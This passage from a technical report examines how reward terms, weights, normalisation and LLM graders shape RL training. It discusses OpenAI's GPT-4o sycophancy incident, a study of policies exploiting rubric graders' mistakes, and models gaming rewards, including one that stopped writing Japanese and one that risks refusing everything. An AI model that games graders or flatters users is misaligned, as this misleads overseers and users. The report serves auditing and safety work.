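These figures depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths. They also count later rewards in full, although nearly all the papers discounted them during training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall result, which seems right given the size of the gaps.

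The designers could argue that if the collision penalty is too large, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move, much as a model might learn to refuse every request. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. They recommend writing down the true reward separately from any temporary additions, so that readers can tell them apart.

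The same calculation works for a safety reward. The 5% and 35% thresholds in the refusal example are also indifference points, and a developer could check before training whether they match the company's policy. The result would hold only to the extent that the grader applied the terms correctly.

### Readable rewards that nobody had checked

Knox and colleagues could find these faults because the rewards had named terms and stated numbers. The designers and the reviewers at respected journals and conferences had still missed them. Comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the teams whose rewards failed had probably not done it.

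How they designed the rewards may explain this. All eight teams that described the process had chosen a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This catches faults that show up in the trained policy but may miss those that would appear with longer training, another algorithm or unfamiliar traffic. In most of the papers with shaping terms, they also compared finished policies on measures other than the reward. A reader who saw frequent collisions could not easily tell whether the policy had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged.

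The rewards were also less readable than they looked. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward function, the discount rate, the time step length and the conditions that ended a trip. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors.

Some of the checks are also hard to carry out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions other than this manual one. It calls for automated validation because nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages something undesirable in every traffic situation. Conversations vary at least as much as traffic, so manual checks of safety rewards for chatbots have the same limitation.

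### What OpenAI knew about sycophancy, and when

A reward whose terms each pass a check can still fail when a developer adds another term. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The fault looks obvious in hindsight, so it helps to separate what OpenAI knew before the release from what it worked out later.

OpenAI knew which signals it was using, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The update also included changes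 to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It first said, in a post reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May, in what it called an "early assessment", it blamed the changes' combined effect on its primary reward signal and thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

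Because the reward signals were separate, OpenAI could identify a suspected cause of the sycophancy within days, but the separation didn't reveal the problem in advance. A careful reading of the list of signals might not have revealed it either. By OpenAI's account, the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and the company mentions no separate term for it. If that protection was only a side effect of a broader signal, nothing on the list would have shown an inspector that a new signal might weaken it. Comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have been more useful, because the Model Spec covered sycophancy and the tests did not. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

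### Tracing goblins to a personality reward

A year later, the company traced a fault to one signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the habit continued.

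Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers in the training records that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, and to check how the reward signals had scored each group. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

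This case is good evidence that separate reward terms make training easier to audit, because the records listed each score separately. From the total reward alone, inspectors could have learned that outputs with goblins scored higher, but not which signal was responsible. The case is also closer to language-model safety training than the driving rewards are, because it involves a model in public use and a reward for a quality that is hard to define.

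But the investigators had to know which word to look for. Nobody would have predicted goblins from a description of the Nerdy reward, since the personality's instructions asked only for traits such as playful language and enthusiasm for science. Sycophancy would be harder to trace this way because no single word marks it. Even in the goblin case, OpenAI saw the first clear signs in November 2025 and did not retire the personality until March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

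The habit had also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped spread the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. An auditor who examined only conversations where the Nerdy reward applied would have missed much of the problem.

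OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. In its account, OpenAI does not separate the effects of the two measures, so the comparison of scores remains the main evidence that the signal caused the habit. It also does not explain why the signal favoured creatures. Investigators could identify the reward responsible because the signals were separate, but that reward may itself have been a single opaque score.

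### Do separate terms help people notice faults?

OpenAI's investigators already knew that something was wrong. Several experiments have tested whether people with less inside knowledge understand a trained agent better when they can see its reward in parts. These experiments used game-playing agents that choose actions by estimating how much reward will follow. If the reward has named terms, an agent can make a separate estimate for each:

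*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q_c*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q_c* is the future reward that the agent expects from term *c* if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Researchers first split estimates in this way to speed up learning. Others, including Juozapaitis and colleagues in 2019, proposed showing the parts to people as an explanation, usually as a bar for each term.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such bars on 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its target, then saw what it did. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars for six reward terms, such as damage to enemy forts and to friendly ones. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which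 highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (*p* = 0.012, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 80 experiments).

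The agent also had a fault that the researchers had not planted. During training it sometimes made random attacks, including on its own side, and its estimates included the penalties for these accidents. It stopped making random moves after training, but it often still predicted heavy penalties for friendly damage when it attacked an enemy. Its play looked normal because it never seemed to attack a friendly object unless it had no alternative. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars.

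This is close to what advocates of decomposed rewards hope for, because the separate terms revealed a fault that the agent's behaviour did not. But if the four groups were of similar size, only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars noticed it. Anderson and colleagues also picked this result out of 18 categories of comment, so it is more a promising lead than a measured effect.

The explanations took effort to use. At every decision, having both bars and maps slowed people by more than the separate delays from bars and maps added together. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At three decisions, their predictions were the least accurate, while those of people with no explanation were the most accurate. Some said they could not work out which information mattered. The bars could also leave out something important.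 At one decision, the agent's own health was decisive, and everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly.

An auditor of a language model would have far more to inspect. Six bars for each of four possible targets at each of 14 decisions make 336 bars. A rubric with 20 criteria produces 340 grades from just 17 answers, and a training run can involve thousands of answers.

Later work supports the benefit for a task closer to auditing. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities and asked participants to identify those priorities. In a driving game, for example, one agent earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up, while another had these values reversed. Some participants saw reward bars, and some saw a selection of the agent's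 most important moments instead of its most frequent ones. The bars helped more than the selected moments, and having both helped further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

In the Pacman version of this experiment, even the researchers could not infer the agents' preferences from the reward values. An ordinary pill was worth less than anything else Pacman could eat, but the maze held so many pills that an agent with equal weights on every term concentrated on them. Septon and colleagues therefore watched several full games and examined the agents' estimates before deciding which answers were correct.

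These results may not carry over to professional auditors. Most participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which also tested reward bars, described their knowledge of AI as low, and specialists might find more faults with less effort. The results may also not carry over to language models trained with GRPO. Reward bars show the reward an agent predicts from each term, but a model trained with GRPO learns from the combined reward and makes no such predictions, so its auditors would have only the grades of answers it had already written.

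A more direct experiment would plant known faults in a language model's reward, give one group of auditors the separate grades and another only the totals, and count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. None of these user studies did that, and the cases from OpenAI had no comparison group.

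## Do the written weights show what training will reward most?

The term with the largest weight in a rubric may not be the one that influences training most. A policy trained with GRPO learns only from differences in reward between several answers to the same prompt. If those answers all get the same grade on a term, that term has no influence for that prompt, however large its weight.

### When a weight of 3 does nothing

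Suppose a developer sets the reward at *R* = 3 × safety + helpfulness, where safety is 0 or 1 and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1. For four answers to one prompt, GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward if all four are safe | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Advantage if all four are safe | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
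| Reward if only answer 4 is unsafe | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage if only answer 4 is unsafe | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.75 | −1.72 |

When all four answers are safe, each gets the same 3 points for safety. GRPO removes these points when it subtracts the mean, so the advantages would be the same with a safety weight of 0 or 300. When answer 4 is unsafe, the safety term dominates, but raising the weight from 3 to 30 would move that answer's advantage only from −1.72 to −1.73, because no advantage in a group of four can fall below −√3.

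Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for a term's real influence. If *wₖ* is the stated weight, *σₖ* the standard deviation of the term's grades within the group and *σ_R* the standard deviation of the total reward, then

effective weight = *wₖσₖ* / *σ_R*.

In the all-safe group, the effective weights are 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. In the group with one unsafe answer, they are 1.14 and 0.20, so the stated ratio of 3 to 1 becomes almost 6 to 1. Since *σ_R* depends on every term, changing one weight also changes the influence of the others. In a simple grid game, Girgis and colleagues found that the effective weights for reaching the goal and avoiding lava reversed order partway through training.

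### Terms that every answer passes or fails

A reward term is saturated when nearly every answer passes it. If correctness is the only term and every answer in a group is correct, the answers all get the same reward and the group gives "no useful relative advantage" (*Save Your Saturated Data*, 2026). With several terms, the group still trains the policy, but only on the terms whose scores differ between answers.

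Late in training, a safety term normally gives every answer in a group the same score. If a policy gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four contain no unsafe answer, and helpfulness alone decides their advantages. Larger groups reduce this share somewhat, to 85% with 16 answers. The safety term still penalises an unsafe answer when one appears. In the other groups, nothing in the reward opposes a change that makes answers more helpful but brings them closer to being unsafe.

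A saturated reward term can make up most of the average score while contributing nothing to training, because GRPO subtracts any reward that all the answers share. In the all-safe group above, safety supplies 3 of the average 3.5 points but none of the training signal. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, observed that a term for correct formatting may saturate early, and they argue that it then dominates the total reward. It may well make up most of the total, but it stops affecting training once every answer earns the same formatting score.

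The same cancellation is more dangerous when every answer is unsafe. If all four answers in the example were unsafe, their rewards would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the most helpful unsafe answer would get an advantage of 1.34. No safety weight can prevent this, because the safety score it multiplies is zero for every answer.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect of a small reward term in such groups. An AI agent earned 10 points for completing a task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and a small extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions still varied, and normalisation scaled these differences up to full size. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward, and the largest advantages were about the same size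 in all three runs. The agent became very good at predicting its surroundings, but its success rate fell to 1% or less in each run. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did about as well as one trained without the prediction reward. This is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the algebra behind it is easy to check.

### The term that varies most

Between these extremes, a term with more variable grades has more influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that if equally weighted terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the first.

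Ichihara and colleagues saw the consequences in English-to-Japanese translation. The reward had one term for accuracy and one for readability, and readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model rated the GRPO-trained model's translations above the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. That figure rose to 69% when the researchers normalised each term separately.

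A term may have high variance only because its scores are noisy, which doesn't make it important. In a simpler experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a policy on three terms that all depended on the same underlying quality but had very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned the less noisy terms slowly or not at all. In a safety reward, an erratic grader could therefore outweigh a consistent one.

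*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance directly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without an answer key. One term rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other attempts, and the other rewarded the model's confidence in its own words. Both had a weight of 0.5. At every training step, the researchers calculated how strongly each term pushed on the probabilities of the words in the answers. When they added the terms before normalising, the push from confidence was 10 to 20 times as strong as that from agreement. By step 280, the model trained this way solved 46.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while a model trained with separate normalisation solved 67.2%.

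### Normalising each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had popularised separate normalisation that January in *GDPO*, arguing that adding terms together before normalising discards information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two yes-or-no terms, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. With the formula used for the table above, the advantages would be −1 and 1.) So when one answer fails both terms, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one term or both.

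*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to graded scores, where the policy cannot learn to produce a balanced answer over a lopsided one with the same total.

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) first calculates an advantage for each term *k* and answer *j*,

*Aₖⱼ* = (*rₖⱼ* − mean of term *k* in the group) / standard deviation of term *k* in the group,

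and only then combines them:

*Aⱼ* = Σ *wₖAₖⱼ*.

A response that passes both terms now earns 1.41 when compared with one that fails both, while passing only one term still earns 0.71. A last step then rescales these results across the whole training batch so that adding terms does not make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The mathematics reward had one term for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

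| Test and model | Measure | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

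GDPO did better than GRPO on every line, but the two DeepSeek models had scored 29.8% and 55.4% on AIME before this training. Both methods shortened the answers without improving accuracy, and GDPO lost less accuracy. GRPO was slightly ahead on some easier tests. *What Broke & Why*, whose experiments ran on one or a few processors, has a chapter on GDPO called "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

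Separate normalisation did not give developers reliable control through the weights either. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Staying short was much easier than being correct, so the policy learned to stay short first at all of these weights. Adding a gate, so that only correct answers could earn the length point, worked better. The 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of its answers were now too long. With this gate, lowering the length weight made overlong answers steadily more common, as a reader of the weights would expect.

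### A different trade-off from the one on paper

Joarder and colleagues say that normalising each term separately lets the weights control the mix of terms "as intended". Whether it does depends on what the developer meant by the weights. A safety weight of 3 could mean that one safety failure cancels out three full points of helpfulness, or that safety shapes the policy three times as much as helpfulness does. Adding the terms before normalising preserves the trade-off between safety and helpfulness points within a group, but lets each term's influence vary. Normalising before adding fixes each term's influence, as long as every term varies, but lets the trade-off vary.

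Changing the prices can reverse a ranking. Take four answers and give safety and helpfulness equal weights:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Add, then normalise | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.04 | −0.96 |
| Normalise, then add | 0.42 | 0.42 | −1.58 | 0.73 |

Under separate normalisation, an unsafe answer gets the highest advantage because it is 0.04 points more helpful than the rest. The helpfulness scores are so close together that dividing by their standard deviation greatly enlarges this lead. In this group, a safety weight above about 1.16 would prevent the reversal, but an inspector could not calculate that threshold from the rubric.

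Girgis and colleagues, who also normalise terms separately, acknowledge in general terms that this does not exactly preserve the original objective. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate mobile phones, rejects separate normalisation because it can change the rankings given by the reward the developers wrote.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in training. Its mathematics reward gave equal weight to a main term for correctness and a secondary term for length. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and one scores 0.01 lower on length. That answer gets −2.47. In another group, where four answers are correct with full marks for length and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer can therefore be penalized more for a trivial difference in length than a wrong answer is in another group.

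On benchmarks, a model trained with GDPO at the stated weights scored 7.9 points lower in mathematics than one trained without the secondary terms, but 5.3 points higher in writing. CONCUR adjusts the secondary scores so that they cannot contradict the main term's ranking. By default, the adjusted scores also cannot distinguish between answers that already have full marks on the main term.

Two developers who publish the same rubric could train quite different models if they handle this division differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) drops division by the standard deviation because it makes scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 as far apart as 0, 0.5 and 1. In its test, the reward then rose faster and peaked higher. But when Liu and colleagues dropped the division in their tool-use experiment, none of the trained model's answers had the correct format.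 *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a minimum for the divisor, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all terms by one shared number to keep their proportions.

### Terms that count the same thing twice

Overlapping terms also distort the weights, even when each term is normalised separately. Suppose a reward has three equally weighted terms: "contains an apology", "sounds polite" and "contains no disallowed content". If the first two always get the same verdict and the third is unrelated to them, then by Ichihara and colleagues' formula, each courtesy term has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the disallowed-content term has a correlation of only 0.45. Courtesy therefore has twice the influence of safety, even though the rubric weights all three terms equally.

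Weights set by hand aren't corrected for overlap between reward terms. Fitting the weights to a desired ranking of answers, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards, can compensate for this overlap, but only to the extent that the policy's own answers resemble those in the fitting data.

Terms can also conflict, as safety and helpfulness often do when a user asks for something dangerous. When two equally weighted terms are normalised separately, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage if the terms are uncorrelated, but only 0.32 if their correlation with each other is −0.8. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further risk of adding the terms before normalising. Opposed terms nearly cancel in the total, so GRPO divides by a very small number and amplifies whatever is left, including noise.

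### One unsafe answer under a sum, a gate and a product

How a developer combines the terms matters as much as the weights. Here are four possible answers to a dangerous request, with invented scores. The gate cancels the whole reward of an unsafe answer. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Answer | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Sum, 0.5*s* + *h* | Sum, 3*s* + *h* | Gate on 3*s* + *h* | Product, *s* × *h* |
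|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 (−0.56) | 3.1 (0.80) | 3.1 (0.85) | 0.1 (−0.30) |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 (1.30) | 3.6 (1.17) | 3.6 (1.14) | 0.6 (1.71) |
| Unsafe and vague | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 (−1.30) | 0.4 (−1.17) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.70) |
| Unsafe and detailed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 (0.56) | 0.9 (−0.80) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.70) |

With a low safety weight, training on the sum makes the detailed unsafe answer more likely and the bare refusal less likely. A safety weight of 3 corrects the order, but the sum still scores the detailed unsafe answer above the vague one. If the group contained only unsafe answers, training on the sum would push the policy towards the most detailed one. The gate and the product would score them all 0, so the policy would learn nothing from that group.

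The product differs from the gate mainly in how it treats the bare refusal, which gets a negative advantage despite being perfectly safe. That suits a developer who wants models to offer safe alternatives, as OpenAI did with its product reward for GPT-5, but it would be a poor choice where a plain refusal is the best answer. The QA-LIGN training method uses a minimum rule, in which the worst grade sets the score and higher grades cannot make up for it.

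Strict rules can also be hard to learn from. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a benchmark whose score multiplies several safety checks, so one violation makes it 0. The model scored 0.651 before this training. Using the benchmark score as the reward lowered that to 0.612, which they attribute to the model getting no learning signal after a violation. An equally weighted sum did much worse, at 0.445. The car made more progress along its route but left the drivable area more often. Their own method automatically raised the weight on a safety rule whenever the car broke it more than 1% of the time, and reached 0.774. Its weights changed throughout training, so an inspector would need their history as well as their starting values.

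### What to request besides the weights

The most useful extra statistic to log is each term's standard deviation within groups, because an inspector can use it to calculate the effective weights. Averages over a whole batch are not enough. Wang logged only those averages, so Wang could not tell from the logs how much of the variation came from the prediction reward and how much from the penalty for invalid actions, and had to infer the cause from further training runs.

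Correlations between terms within groups would reveal double counting and terms that cancel each other. Pass rates over training show when a term saturates, but they should be read alongside the share of groups in which every answer got the same grade. A safety term with a 50% pass rate can look informative yet have no influence, because every answer passes in half the groups and every answer fails in the other half.

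An inspector also needs the normalisation code, because details that no rubric mentions can change the result. The software in Wang's experiments pooled every step of every attempt, up to about 200 items, whereas a description of GRPO would suggest that it compared four attempts with one another. This pooling raised the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14.

Developers could log more direct measures too. *LightningRL* (2026) reports a "collapse ratio", the share of answer pairs in a group whose advantages are almost equal, which shows how often training fails to distinguish between answers. Joarder and colleagues' measurement shows how strongly each term affects training at every step. It needs little extra computation because it calculates the effect only as far as the word probabilities, without tracing it through the whole network.

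## Do graders measure what the terms say?

An inspector who calculates effective weights from the training logs has to assume that the grades in those logs are correct. A criterion may read "tells the user to see a doctor", but the policy earns the points for any answer the grader accepts. If the grader also accepts "many people find these symptoms worrying", training will reward that sentence too, and the log will record it as meeting the criterion.

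### One grader checked by three others

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often a policy earns points it does not deserve. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive, in the other.

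After every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel had the same rubrics, weights and grading instructions as the training grader, and its grades did not affect training. Any gap between the panel's reward and the training grader's therefore comes from how the graders applied the criteria.

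On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Even at 83% agreement, many of the points a grader awards can be undeserved. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the answers met 30% of the criteria, which is close to the panel's estimate, GPT-4o-mini would have credited 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of them, and nearly a third of those credits would have been wrong before training began.

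### The exploitation rate

To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. They called a new credit incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that are incorrect:

exploitation rate = Σ *wₖNₖJₖ* / Σ *wₖNₖ*.

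Here *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, *Nₖ* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 if not, and *Jₖ* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 if not. The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt. Suppose a policy gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would be 0.

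With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

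The policy trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, did improve at first. In the medical run, its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising. Its scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then falling to 0.277. The researchers say this decline erased 25% of the gain, but their published scores give 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 on HealthBench and kept almost all of its gain.

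Some of the rise in the exploitation rate could be noise. Answers and verdicts vary between checkpoints, so some criteria gain and lose credit by chance. These are often borderline cases, and they make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The HealthBench scores and the widening gap between the two rewards don't depend on how that rate is calculated, so they are stronger evidence that the policy was exploiting its grader.

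### Three recurring mistakes

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training grader and the panel, and wrote a sentence on why the grader had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to stop taking the tablets and call a doctor | "Call your doctor about these symptoms." |
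| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Warns against taking the two medicines together | "Ask a pharmacist before starting the second medicine." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Gives the maximum daily dose for an adult | "Taking too much can damage your liver." |

The errors on compound criteria are surprising because the instructions told graders to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, except for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including". Rubric writers can avoid many of these errors by splitting the criteria. Zhang and colleagues required every item in RubricBench to contain exactly one constraint, and most of OpenAI's propositions for refusals are similarly short. But splitting would not prevent the other two kinds of mistake, which account for almost two-thirds of the cases.

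GPT-4o-mini gave incorrect credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. An auditor who has time to read only a few hundred verdicts could therefore start with criteria that contain an "and". In a safety rubric, such a criterion might be "warns that the plan is dangerous and gives no operational details". A grader that checked only for the warning would reward an answer that also gave the details.

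The study shows less about graders missing forbidden content, which is the error that makes a safety gate fail. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so an incorrect credit usually meant that the grader had marked as present something the response did not contain.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which uses no outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

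Δ = average of [ℓ(answer given the prompt) − ℓ(answer given the prompt and rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the answers average −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not show that the gap had stopped closing.

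The measure probably works because the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. The panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 on the medical rubrics when its instructions included them, far more than any trained policy earned without them. A policy moves towards those answers as it learns to satisfy the rubric, but not necessarily as it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. The researchers also checked whether longer answers could explain the result. If they did, the gap should have kept closing where answers grew most, but those were the runs where it stopped.

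The gap is more useful to developers than to outside auditors, because calculating it requires the policy's probabilities, which companies rarely share in full. The gap also does not show which criterion the grader is getting wrong. The evidence so far comes from one model family and one training recipe.

### How reliable is the panel?

The exploitation rate treats the panel's unanimous rejections as correct. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1.

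By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel that checked it. When GPT-OSS-120B credited a criterion and the panel rejected it, an expert might well have agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, so its exploitation rates of 15% to 28% could include many of the panel's mistakes. The researchers' rates are a conservative lower bound, as they claim, only if experts would uphold nearly all of the panel's unanimous rejections. The findings about GPT-4o-mini are more reliable, because it was less accurate by both standards.

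Requiring three graders to agree offers limited protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a grader that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, as judged by human labels, compared with about half expected if their mistakes were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated them. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because the human raters had worked from different instructions on many of the tests.

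Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, for lack of computing power, so their margins of error reflect variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Better grading is a limited remedy, since even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Strict graders and lenient graders

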